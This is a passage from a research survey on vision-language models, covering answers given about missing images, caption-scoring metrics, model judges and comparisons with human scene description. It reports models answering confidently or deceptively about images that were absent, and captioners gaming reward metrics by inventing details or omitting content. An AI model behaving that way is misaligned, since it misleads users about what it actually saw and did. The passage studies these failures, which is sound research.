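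The language prior alone doesn't explain these answers. Lan and colleagues also measured log p(yes) − log p(no), which is positive when the model leans towards "yes". Without an image, the models showed little preference for either answer. When the object was replaced, the value stayed clearly higher than it was without an image. The rest of the picture must have made the models favour "yes", as a baseball field would for a question about a glove. The answers therefore relied on the wrong part of the image. Vo and colleagues' results with backgrounds support this. A missing-image test can't detect this problem, because it removes the misleading scene along with the object.

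Lan and colleagues also added "unknown" as a possible answer. When they covered the picture in heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma 3 chose it 78% of the time. Neither model ever chose it when they supplied no picture, even though both could evidently express uncertainty about a bad one.

### How far does training remove the fault?

OpenAI has tried to train its models to admit when an image is missing. It gave GPT-5 tasks that the model couldn't complete, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. To test the model, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the earlier model o3 responded deceptively 87% of the time, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so 9% of the time. OpenAI's launch announcement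 describes this behaviour as giving confident answers about images that weren't there.

The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, gives a rate of about 34% for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.2, the rate was 88.8% when the question demanded a strict format and 54% when it didn't. (These figures count any attempt at an answer, so they may not be fully comparable with the earlier 9%.)

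OpenAI says GPT-5.2 put instructions such as "Only output an integer" ahead of admitting that it couldn't answer. That would explain the gap between 88.8% and 54%, but not the rise from 34% to 54% on questions without a strict format. Deception in ordinary ChatGPT use fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2, so a model can become more honest in general and still get worse at admitting that it can't answer.

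The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) don't include the missing charts. The card does report that on health questions, GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information might be missing. Anthropic runs a similar test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with missing context, such as absent attachments.

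The 9% for GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with the results of Asadi and colleagues, since GPT-5 was one of the models that produced mirages on Phantom-0. The tests used different questions and settings, and the training may have worked better for charts than for X-rays or license plates. If so, the model learned to recognise certain kinds of incomplete request but not to check for an image in general.

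Developers can prevent most mirages without training models to avoid them, because ordinary software can check whether a message has an attachment. Asadi and colleagues also cite their work on a system for heart images that compares its models' answers with and without the image. The system produced no mirages, although the individual models in it still did. Such checks would make these products safer, but a check for an attachment doesn't change how a model uses the images it receives, so the model could still report four legs on a five-legged puma.

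## Do caption scores reward accuracy or fluency?

Developers often need to judge thousands of image descriptions, so they mostly use automatic scores instead of human readers. These scores can change how models write, because developers use them to choose between models and sometimes train a model to raise its score. If a score rewards plausible guesses, training on it will teach models to guess.

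### Counting shared words

The oldest scores compare a description with reference captions that people wrote for the same picture. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) point out in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* that these scores ignore the picture and assume that the references describe it perfectly.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it finds the precision pₙ, the share of the description's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Then

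BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B is a penalty for short descriptions. For a description of c words and a reference of r words, B equals exp(1 − r/c) if c < r and 1 otherwise.

Suppose a picture shows a woman sitting on a low wall with a phone, and its only reference caption is "a woman sitting on a wall talking on a phone". Here are two invented descriptions of it.

| Description | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | B | BLEU |
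|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a woman talking on a phone" (true) | 6/6 | 4/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| "a woman sitting on a bench talking on a phone" (false) | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1 | 0.66 |

The false description scores twice as high. "Sitting on a bench" gets one word wrong, but it also adds "sitting", "woman sitting on" and other n-grams from the reference. Even without the penalty for shortness, the false description would score higher, at 0.66 to 0.60. A model that recognised the wall would score 1. If it can't identify what the woman is sitting on, it scores higher by guessing a bench than by leaving the phrase out.

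METEOR matches single words, accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, and gives more weight to recall, the share of the reference's words that the description includes. CIDEr, which Vedantam and colleagues designed for captions in 2015, gives more weight to distinctive n-grams. The weight of an n-gram k in a caption s is

gₖ(s) = (count of k in s / number of n-grams in s) × log(N / Nₖ),

where N is the number of pictures in the test set and Nₖ is the number whose references contain k. "On a" therefore counts for almost nothing, and "phone" counts for much more. For each n, CIDEr compares the list of weights g(c) for the description with the list g(sⱼ) for each of the m references:

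CIDErₙ = (1/m) × Σⱼ [g(c) · g(sⱼ)] / [‖g(c)‖ × ‖g(sⱼ)‖].

Each term is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if the captions share no n-grams with nonzero weight. The final score is the average of these terms for n = 1 to 4. The standard version, CIDEr-D, multiplies this by 10, and researchers usually report the result as a percentage, so values above 100 are common.

CIDEr-D also multiplies each comparison by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length in words. This makes it useless for many of the long descriptions that models write today. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) report in *The Devil is in the EOS* that PaliGemma's captions of about ten words scored 0.00 against references averaging 136 words. They attribute such results to the larger number of n-grams that can fail to match. If they used the standard version of the metric, the length penalty is probably the main cause,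 since a difference of 100 words multiplies the score by about 10⁻⁶⁰.

### Comparing contents, or using the picture

SPICE converts the description and the references into scene graphs, which list objects, their attributes and the relations between them. It then combines precision P and recall R into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). In the wall example, the reference contains three objects (woman, wall, phone) and two relations (sitting on, talking on). The true description contains three of these five items and nothing else, so it scores 0.75. The false description contains the same three items plus two wrong ones, so it scores 0.60. SPICE ranks the true description higher, but it still counts anything the references leave out as wrong.

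Scores like SPICE largely ignore fluency. CAPTURE, a newer relative of SPICE, also computes an F1 score from objects, attributes and relations. When Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva stopped PaliGemma from ending its captions, the text rambled, and its coherence, as rated by GPT-4, fell from 3.57 to 1.37 out of 5. But its CAPTURE score rose from 31.0 to 40.0 because the longer text mentioned more of what was in the references.

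CLIPScore rates how well a caption matches an image without using reference captions. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images from the web to give an image and a matching text similar vectors. The score is 2.5 times the cosine similarity of the two vectors, or 0 if the similarity is negative. Since one vector represents the whole caption, CLIPScore is better at measuring whether the caption broadly matches the image than at detecting small errors.

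Language models can also score captions. CLAIR uses a language model to compare a caption with the references, while FLEUR uses a model that takes the image as input. Sarto and colleagues collected results for such scores on two tests. One measures how well a score's ordering of captions agrees with expert ratings, from 0 for no relation to 100 for the same order. The other, FOIL, replaces one object word in a correct caption with a wrong one and measures how often the correct version gets the higher score, which would be 50% by chance.

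| Score | What it compares the caption with | Agreement with experts | Prefers the correct caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Words in references | 30.8 | 66.2% |
| METEOR | Words in references | 41.8 | 70.1% |
| CIDEr | Words in references, weighted | 43.9 | 85.7% |
| SPICE | Objects and relations in references | 44.9 | 75.5% |
| CLIPScore | Picture | 51.2 | 87.2% |
| CLAIR | References, using a language model | 48.3 | 81.4% |
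| FLEUR | Picture, using a vision-language model | 53.0 | 96.8% |

CIDEr does reward accuracy, since it scores the correct caption higher 86% of the time. But the two captions in this test differ by only one word. Captions from different models also differ in length, phrasing and choice of detail, which can affect the score more than one wrong object does. CLAIR agrees with experts better than CIDEr does but is worse at rejecting the wrong object, so a score can match people's general preferences without being especially sensitive to errors.

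For some uses, a single wrong word can make a caption useless. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of captions for blind people's photographs of products, rejects BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE as tests of whether a caption identifies the product correctly. A caption that gets only the type of soup wrong will still share most of its words with the reference.

### The invented bench

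*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case much like the woman on the wall. A captioning system called Neural Baby Talk wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. Another system, TopDown, wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone. The caption with the bench scored higher than the correct one on CIDEr (0.87 to 0.54) and SPICE (0.22 to 0.13), but lower on METEOR (0.23 to 0.26).

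To measure such errors directly, they introduced CHAIR, which comes in two versions:

CHAIR per object = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR per sentence = sentences with an invented object / all sentences.

The bench was one of three objects in its caption, so the score per object was 0.33. CHAIR recognises 80 kinds of object from the COCO collection and their synonyms. It counts an object as invented if neither COCO's labels for the picture nor the reference captions include it.

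They then compared captioning models before and after training for higher CIDEr scores. In this training, the model writes captions, CIDEr scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write captions like the high-scoring ones.

| Model | CIDEr: before → after | Sentences with an invented object: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
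| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |

CIDEr scores rose for all five models, but invented objects also became more common in three of them. The clearest case is TopDown, which gained almost ten points while the share of its sentences with an invented object rose by more than half. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise invented objects enough, which fits the bench example.

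The table also contains evidence in CIDEr's favour. Before the special training, those of the five models with higher CIDEr scores always invented fewer objects. Neural Baby Talk, which is not one of the five, broke the pattern by inventing fewer objects than TopDown with a slightly lower CIDEr score of 105.1. FC improved on both measures. So CIDEr was a fairly good guide to which of these models invented fewer objects, but a worse guide to whether a model invented fewer objects after being trained on CIDEr. For individual captions, high scores on CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE were only weakly correlated with the absence of invented objects (0.17 to 0.32).

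Captions can become more truthful while the usual scores get worse, as happened with another model trained to write captions that a second network couldn't distinguish from human ones. With this training, CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but the share of sentences with an invented object also fell, from 10.7% to 8.2%. Human raters had found the captions written with and without this training about equally good.

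### Errors that follow the language prior

Rohrbach and colleagues also studied where the invented objects came from. They trained one model to predict each word from the preceding words alone, and another to predict objects from the picture alone. In one example, a captioning system added a fork to its description of a plate of broccoli. "Fork" was the language model's top prediction, but it wasn't among the image model's top predictions.

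They repeated this comparison on versions of TopDown with different parts removed. The more objects a version invented, the more its errors tended to resemble the language model's rather than the image model's. During FC's training, errors resembled the language model's at first and the image model's later, which suggests the system learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture well. This evidence is correlational and comes from a few closely related systems, but it fits the later measurements of how little the image contributes to most words.

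Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, repeated the CIDEr comparison with larger models and added pictures of less familiar objects. On ordinary COCO pictures, the harm was smaller. Training on CIDEr raised the share of sentences with an invented object from 10.0% to 10.9% for the VinVL model, and lowered it from 8.9% to 8.1% for OFA, the strongest model they tested. On the pictures of less familiar objects, it raised the share for both models, from 21.2% to 32.1% for VinVL and from 10.2% to 12.4% for OFA, even though their CIDEr scores on these pictures also rose.

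They suggest that CIDEr training encourages models to include more details, even at the risk of getting them wrong. That would explain the difference between the two sets of pictures, since a guess about a familiar scene will often be right. After this training, VinVL described a face painted on a green rubbish bin as a picture of a dog.

### Length without information

Newer models write much longer descriptions, and developers often treat length as a sign of detail. *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) separated length from detail. For each of 5,000 COCO pictures with five human captions, GPT-4o-mini wrote two longer versions of one caption. The padded version repeated the same content in more words, such as "engaged in the activity of playing" instead of "playing". The informative version added details from the other four captions.

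They defined a description as more specific if it fits fewer pictures. To measure this, they used CLIPScore to compare each description with all 5,000 pictures and noted the rank of the picture it described. A rank of 1 means the description scored highest with its own picture.

| Description | Average rank of the right picture |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, describing the picture itself | 7.9 |
| Informative version | 12.2 |
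| Original human caption | 26.8 |
| Padded version | 34.2 |

Thirty people then chose between pairs of descriptions, with the informative and padded versions matched for length, and they preferred the informative ones. So people value information and not only length, at least when they can see the picture. The padded versions have the same content as the originals, so the two should have tied in rank. The padded versions' slightly worse rank may reflect a bias in CLIP, which was probably trained on the original COCO captions.

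When Kapur and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and more specific. A 200-character limit produced less specific descriptions than the request for conciseness, even when the descriptions were the same length.

A specific caption can still be false, however. They took 37 informative captions without errors and changed one detail in each to make it false. The average rank worsened from 17.1 to 30.9, so the measure detected many of the errors. But 30.9 is still slightly better than the 34.2 for padded captions in the full set. The comparison is rough because the pictures differ, but it suggests that a detailed caption with a false detail can score as well as a true but wordy one.

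### What sways a model judge

A vision-language model acting as a judge can in principle compare every statement with the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges do this when choosing between two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. For all six judges in this comparison, the image added less than three percentage points on one benchmark and at most about four on another.

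On its own, this shows only that the judges could usually manage without the image, much as vision-language models can guess many benchmark answers. Zou and colleagues therefore separated the cases where people preferred the more informative answer from those where they preferred the less informative one. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 59 points lower in the second group (roughly 26%, against 85% in the first). One question was about the name of a park, which the picture didn't show. The judge chose an answer that gave a name and claimed it was written on a bench. When asked the question directly, the same model correctly replied that the picture didn't show the name.

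The bias wasn't only about length, since the gap for GPT-4o was still 44.6 points after the researchers made the answers equally long. Part of the gap may come from close calls, where people's preferences are nearly random and a judge that breaks ties in favour of detail will look worse than it is, but that would not explain the park example. The judges improved when the researchers had them first correct the answers using the image and then compare the answers with the corrected version. This supports the view that the judges had visual information they weren't using.

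Model judges also favour their own captions. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models each caption 4,500 pictures and then score all 54,000 captions, both with and without references. A model may give its own captions high scores because they are good, so the study adjusted for how generous each judge was and how well each set of captions scored with the other judges. All 12 models still favoured their own captions, whereas only about half would be expected to without such a bias.

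A suggested explanation for why models score their own captions highly is that judges give higher scores to text they assign high probability, and a model assigns high probability to its own text. If so, a caption's score depends partly on how well it matches the judge's language prior. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own caption an unusually high score even though it contained an invented detail.

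Captions have enough style for a judge to respond to. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), a classifier identified which of four models had written a caption with 99.5% accuracy. Claude tended to mention lighting, for example, and Gemini camera angles. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured how style affects judges of text answers. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The effect may not be as large for captions, which usually have little formatting.

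### Replacing one verdict with many questions

In *CapProbe*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) judge a caption by asking small factual questions. They divided 346 pictures into regions and had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write multiple-choice questions about each region's colours, positions, numbers and other features. After people checked them, 25,650 questions remained, about 74 per picture. A text-only model answers each question from the caption alone, or replies that the caption doesn't provide the answer.

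This gives two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions the reader answers, and accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. The overall score is the product of the two. These are four of the 13 captioning models tested.

| Captioning model | Average length (tokens) | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 173 | 36.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 50.5% | 93.9% |
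| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58.3% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 | 73.7% | 93.3% |

All 13 models were between 92.7% and 94.5% accurate, so the ranking depended almost entirely on coverage. Longer captions tended to cover more, but not always. For example, Kimi K2.5 covered slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer tokens.

The accuracy of about 93% is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many of the models' statements were true, because the questions are about things in the picture. If a caption adds a dog to an empty lawn, its score doesn't drop unless a question happens to involve the dog. Making a caption longer is therefore more likely to raise its score than to lower it.

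The score also depends on the reader's own guesses. For Gemini's captions, the overall score was 68.7% with the usual reader, 43.3% with a smaller model from the same family and 78.2% with a small Llama model. The Llama reader answered more questions correctly than the usual reader judged answerable from the captions. It probably guessed some of them, as models do when an image is missing. All three readers ranked the three best captioning models in the same order, so the method is more reliable for comparing models than for measuring any one of them. Gemini's first place warrants some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

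### Rewarding silence

If training on CIDEr encourages models to say too much, training on CHAIR could encourage them to say too little. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023. The reward for one version was 1 minus the per-object CHAIR score, which is precision, the share of the objects it named that were in the picture. A caption that names a single object correctly earns the full reward. The reward for another version was an F1 score, which also depends on how many of the picture's objects the caption names.

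| Reward | Named objects that were present (precision) | Present objects that were named (recall) | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| Low CHAIR | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| F1 score | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

The model trained on CHAIR alone learned to avoid errors by leaving out most of the scene. Training with the F1 reward kept almost all the improvement in precision and lowered recall by about one point. The researchers trained each version only once and used an old model, but the difference between 20.6% and 70.2% is too large for these limitations to matter much. The F1 result also shows that training could make the original model invent fewer objects without making it omit many more real ones.

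In a further test, they added METEOR and BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, to the F1 reward. BLEU rose from 1.5 to 6.6, while CHAIR per object barely changed, from 6.8% to 6.9%. The model had learned to write more like the references without becoming more accurate about which objects were present.

Even a good balance between precision and recall leaves most of a description unchecked. For one picture, the original InstructBLIP described a pair of zebras playfully fighting, while the improved version described several zebras, some "standing on top of each other". For both captions, CHAIR and the F1 reward register only that zebras are present.

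*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) extends the reward to colours, counts, positions and other details. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the model's caption with a reference, lists the points on which they differ, and checks each one against the picture. It can decide that either caption is right, that both are, or that neither is. If the model's caption has weighted errors E_A, the reference has E_B, there are D differences and W is the greatest weight an error can have, one version of the reward is

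R = ½ − ½ × (E_A − E_B) / (W × D),

with the fraction limited to values between −1 and 1. The reward is above ½ if the model's caption has fewer or less serious errors than the reference. Omissions count as errors too, and so does hedging when the picture is clear.

For comparison, other copies of the model were trained on a single overall mark from the same judge. They soon invented less, but their captions became much shorter and left out more. The effect was worst when the judge had no reference. Without one, the score for counting objects on a separate captioning test fell from 44.1 to 31.1, while with the claim-by-claim reward it rose to 49.8. A single mark, like CHAIR, can evidently train a model to avoid errors by saying less.

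Claim-by-claim scoring lets developers adjust the trade-off between invented details and missing facts, but doesn't remove it. When all errors had equal weight, captions averaged 2.18 invented details and 0.49 missing facts. When serious errors counted up to twice as much as minor ones, the averages were 1.32 and 0.92.

The results still depend on the judge. Three human experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87%. Without a human-written reference to guide it, the judge found only 0.97 invented details per caption instead of 1.52, so a caption can look more accurate because the judge missed its mistakes. Gemini also wrote the captions that the model first learned from, assigned its rewards and judged the main test. Given Koyama and colleagues' findings on self-preference, an independent judge would make the results more convincing.

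### Why a high score doesn't measure concepts

None of these scores measures fluency alone. They reward different combinations of truth, coverage and style.

| Score | Truth | Coverage | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr | Indirectly, through the references | What the references mention | Strong effect of phrasing |
| SPICE, CAPTURE | Indirectly, through the references | What the references mention | Little effect |
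| CLIPScore | Broad match with the picture | Some credit for distinctive details | Some effect |
| CHAIR | 80 kinds of object | None | Little effect |
| Overall mark from a model judge | Partly | Partly | Often a strong effect |
| CapProbe | Only what the questions ask about | Yes | Depends on the reader |
| ClaimDiff-RL | Yes, as far as the judge is right | Yes, as far as the judge is right | Probably little effect |

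Even a perfect measure of truth and coverage would show only that the words fit the pictures in the test, not that the concepts are shared. The classifier that labelled snow as "wolf" would score perfectly on photographs of wolves in snow. CHAIR makes this problem worse by counting both poodles and chihuahuas as dogs, so it does not penalize a model that constantly confuses the two.

A low score isn't good evidence against shared concepts either. Someone who describes the light and the mood of a street may get a poor CIDEr score if the references list cars and shops.

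The choice of pictures can therefore matter more than the formula. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested models on pictures with pairs of objects that had never appeared together in the training captions. The share of sentences with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown and from 15.4% to 21.3% for FC. The comparison isn't exact, because the training pictures also changed. But it comes closer to testing concepts than a higher score on familiar scenes would, since recognising a cat shouldn't depend on what usually appears beside it.

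## Do current models describe scenes as well as people, and on the same evidence?

Captioning systems seemed close to human performance years before current models existed. Between 2017 and 2022, developers reported BLEU scores on COCO photographs that approached the human score, although BLEU only counts runs of words that a caption shares with the reference captions. Few of these photographs show people doing anything complicated, so Murlidaran and Eckstein tested nine systems on harder pictures as well. Their study is the best behavioural evidence that current models describe scenes about as well as people do.

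### Nine systems against twenty people

Half of the 200 pictures were a random sample from COCO. Ten research assistants took the other half from films, choosing frames that raised questions about social interactions or complex behaviour. Twenty online workers described each picture, and 50 others voted for the best description. The winner became the "gold standard". Of the remaining 19 descriptions, the four with the most votes formed the top-ranked group and the four with the fewest the bottom-ranked group.

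The researchers scored each description by using a language model to turn it into 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, then measuring how similar those numbers were to the gold standard's. The four older systems, from 2017 to 2022, scored about as well as the bottom-ranked people on COCO photographs but significantly worse than those people on the film stills. The five newer models, from OpenAI and Google, scored close to the top-ranked people on both.

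The film stills are a better test of shared concepts because systems with a poor grasp of a scene did badly on them. For a still of people fleeing a burning town, the 2017 system's description was "A group of people sitting in front of a building."

The newer models might have been trained on the film stills, perhaps with descriptions, so Murlidaran and Eckstein also used 100 pictures that nobody had posted online before the models' release. The newer models again scored close to people, while OFA, the strongest older system, scored far lower. Memorizing particular pictures is therefore unlikely to explain the newer models' scores.

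### What the scores leave open

The scores agreed with human raters better than the raters agreed with each other, but the raters had judged descriptions from three of the older systems, which often made large mistakes. This agreement doesn't show that the scores can distinguish between two good descriptions when one gets an important detail wrong, as with the surfer who was falling off his board.

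Using a single popular description as the standard also favours typical answers. A person who notices something unusual may score badly, while a model trained on a huge number of captions should be good at writing the sentence most people would choose. A more direct test would mix the models' descriptions with the human ones and let people vote on them all.

The newer models' instructions probably helped too. The models were told to give a "best guess" in one sentence and to leave out objects that don't help to explain the scene. Invented objects were most common in the later claims of LLaVA-1.5's captions, and a one-sentence limit leaves little room for later claims.

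Murlidaran and Eckstein also sorted the systems' mistakes into five types. The table gives the average similarity to the gold standard for descriptions with each type of error.

| Error | What went wrong | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.71 |
| Spatial dependence | The description depended on different parts of the picture than people's did | 0.56 |
| Scene understanding | The system recognised a relevant object but left it out | 0.47 |
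| Recognition | The system mistook one object for another | 0.41 |
| Detection | The system missed a relevant object | 0.41 |
| Hallucination | The system mentioned an object with no counterpart in the picture | 0.38 |

The newer models made almost none of these errors except spatial dependence. However, the researchers couldn't inspect these models' internals, so they diagnosed most errors by asking the models questions, such as whether a person beside a wall was holding anything. If a model then named the object correctly, they counted its absence from the description as a scene understanding error. But such a question directs the model to part of the image and suggests that there is something to find, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had detected the object when it wrote the description.

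They also asked these questions only when a description differed from the human ones, so they could have missed errors in descriptions that sounded right. Diagnosing errors by hand took so long that they limited the study to 200 pictures. These problems make the exact error rates uncertain, but they can't explain why the newer models' descriptions were so much closer to the gold standard.

### Covering a third of the picture

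To find out whether people and models relied on the same parts of a picture, Murlidaran and Eckstein used a masking test:

1. They covered about a third of the picture with a soft-edged black mask, and made three versions with the mask in different positions.
2. Sixty new people described the masked pictures, 20 for each position. Each person saw only one version of any picture. The models described all three.
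3. The researchers compared the human descriptions with the gold standard, and each model's descriptions with its own description of the full picture. A large change meant that the covered part mattered.
4. This gave three numbers for people and three for the model. If the correlation between them was more than two standard deviations below the average correlation between people, they recorded a spatial dependence error.

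In the picture of a burning town, one mask apparently hid the fire. The human description and Gemini's both mentioned a woman looking to the right, but no fire. When a different part was covered, both described a fire and people trying to escape, but not the woman. The human viewers and Gemini had relied on similar parts of the picture.

On the film stills, such agreement became more common over the decade, but spatial dependence was still the newer models' main error. On COCO photographs, the error rate was nearly the same for all nine systems. A score based only on the text detects this difference poorly, because spatial dependence errors lowered similarity least. Even the drop from 0.71 to 0.56 may be an overestimate, since it includes the older systems, whose descriptions often had other errors too.

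The masking test is also noisy. With only three numbers on each side, two unrelated sets would have a correlation above 0.5 about a third of the time if the numbers are normally distributed. The test can therefore miss real differences and record accidental ones, which might partly explain why such different systems had the same error rate on COCO. The cut-off also depends on how much people vary. If the correlations between people averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the cut-off would be −1, and no model could fall below it. Still, *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* found a similar difference by altering single objects, so the difference probably isn't just noise.

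It is less clear how much the difference reveals about concepts. If a model can guess the covered part from the rest of the scene, its description will change less, making that part seem unimportant. A person might also recognise an injection mainly by the needle and a model mainly by the nurse's uniform, although both have the concept of an injection. The difference would matter more if the model still reported an injection when the nurse was holding a pen.

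### Do people look where models attend?

Eye movements offer another way to compare the evidence that people and models use. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compares where people looked in 200 COCO photographs with the attention weights of several captioning models. Twenty-two people described the scene, and 27 others described what someone in the picture was paying attention to.

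When two people described the same scene, the correlation between their gaze maps averaged only about 0.25. The best of four small models the researchers trained reached 89% of this human level, and two much larger pretrained models did about as well.

The 89% figure is weak evidence that the best small model relied on the same things as people. The model spread its attention almost evenly over all 196 patches of the picture, while people concentrated on the equivalent of about 26. The comparison used rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, so tiny differences in an almost uniform map count as much as large ones. Attention weights also don't directly measure what affects the words.

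People also need to look around because only the centre of their vision is sharp, whereas these models receive every patch of a picture at once. Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Look Where We Look*, reduced this difference by blurring each picture away from a simulated point of gaze. They set the blur so that a vision-language model's descriptions were as accurate as people's after the same eye movements. They then trained a program to choose where to look next, rewarding it when the model's description came closer to the one it gave for the sharp picture.

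The program was not trained on human eye movements, yet on 147 new pictures it looked at much the same kinds of things as 50 participants did, including text, people and the objects those people were holding or looking at. The main difference was that it looked at people less often. Programs trained to find the smallest object or classify the scene were less humanlike, and so were versions with much weaker or stronger blur.

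The researchers identified important objects by deleting objects from the picture and measuring how much the model's description changed. People looked at these objects more than at the ones whose deletion made no difference. This supports the view that people and models agree on what matters in a scene. Some of the remaining disagreement in the masking test could therefore come from differences between human eyes and vision encoders.

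Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, adds evidence from 4,887 scenes and two models with no special training on gaze. The models predicted where people would look more accurately when given the same task as the people, either searching for an object or viewing freely. This was true even when the object was absent. A model could have learned from text where people tend to look, but the pattern also appeared in the models' internal layers, not just their final answers.

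### Describing blur and blurring the photograph

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested 14 models on greyscale photographs of familiar objects to separate knowing how people see from seeing as they do. At each of eight levels of blur, a model received either the blurred photograph or the sharp one with a statement that the model had the corresponding eyesight. The human results came from an earlier experiment in which four people with normal vision saw the blurred photographs.

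Telling the models about blur had no effect on recognition. At the most severe level, equivalent to 20/940 vision, people could only guess, but models given only a description of the blur still named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly. Blurring the photographs themselves lowered accuracy in all 14 models, and in seven of them it fell about as much as it did for people.

Models and people can lose the same amount of accuracy by missing different photographs. Chen therefore measured their agreement as

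κ = (c − e) / (1 − e),

where c is the share of photographs that both got right or both got wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a model and a person are each right 60% of the time. Then e = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and if c is 0.70, κ is about 0.38. In the experiment, κ was at most 0.35 between a model and people, and 0.40 between two people. So the most humanlike model had nearly as much in common with people as they had with each other.

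This is good evidence for similar object recognition, because the models matched people's failures as well as their successes. But the human sample was tiny, and people saw each photograph for only a fifth of a second. With more time, they might have done better than the models.

The failure of the written descriptions isn't evidence against shared concepts, because a person with normal sight who reads "you have low vision" will still recognise a dog in a sharp photograph. The result does show that a model's recognition of a clear object can depend on the image even when the text gives it a reason to answer differently. Chen also found that, in three open models, information about the object remained in the internal layers when the text described blur, but real blur removed most of it.

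The three leading models in the study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, could still estimate how much blur would harm people's recognition. Their estimates were 80%, 98% and 82% of the actual loss. Visual illusions misled the models themselves much less than they mislead people, but the models could also estimate how often people would be wrong.

| Model | Illusion effect in its own answers, compared with people | Effect it estimated for people, compared with the real one |
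|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 85% |

When Chen told Gemini to answer as a young adult, its illusion effect rose from 20% to 84% of the size of the human effect. The picture hadn't changed, so the increase probably came from Gemini's information about people's mistakes. Even a humanlike error can therefore be poor evidence of humanlike vision if the prompt encourages the model to imitate someone.

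Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, showed almost exactly the human effect for the Müller-Lyer illusion without such a request. But the model made errors only with outward arrowheads, while people also make them with inward ones. It apparently counted part of the arrowheads as part of the line. Its average result matched people's but had a different cause, as with Guest and Martin's two clocks.

### Sitting, walking and blame

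Describing what is in a scene uses only part of a person's understanding of it. In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models with 2,043 people on 15 tasks, using 40 previously unreleased photographs. Some tasks involved describing the scene or listing its objects. Others were about affordances, the actions a scene makes possible, such as where someone could sit or how a blind person could walk through it.

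Most of these questions have no single right answer, so the researchers measured how far a model's answers were from people's:

distance score = (d − L) / (U − L).

Here d is the distance in meaning between the model's answers and people's, L is the usual distance among people answering about the same photograph, and U is a large distance between answers about different photographs. A score of 0 means the model's answers are as close to people's as people's usually are to each other, and a score of 1 means they are as far from people's as if they described a different photograph.

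Given the same instructions as people, the models averaged about 0.18 on general descriptions and similar tasks, and about 0.35 on affordances. The 0.18 average includes some small, weak models, so it is compatible with the near-human descriptions that Murlidaran and Eckstein found. Better prompts helped with questions about emotions and sensations but not with affordances. Newer models weren't clearly better at affordances either, though the trend was toward improvement and slow progress remains possible.

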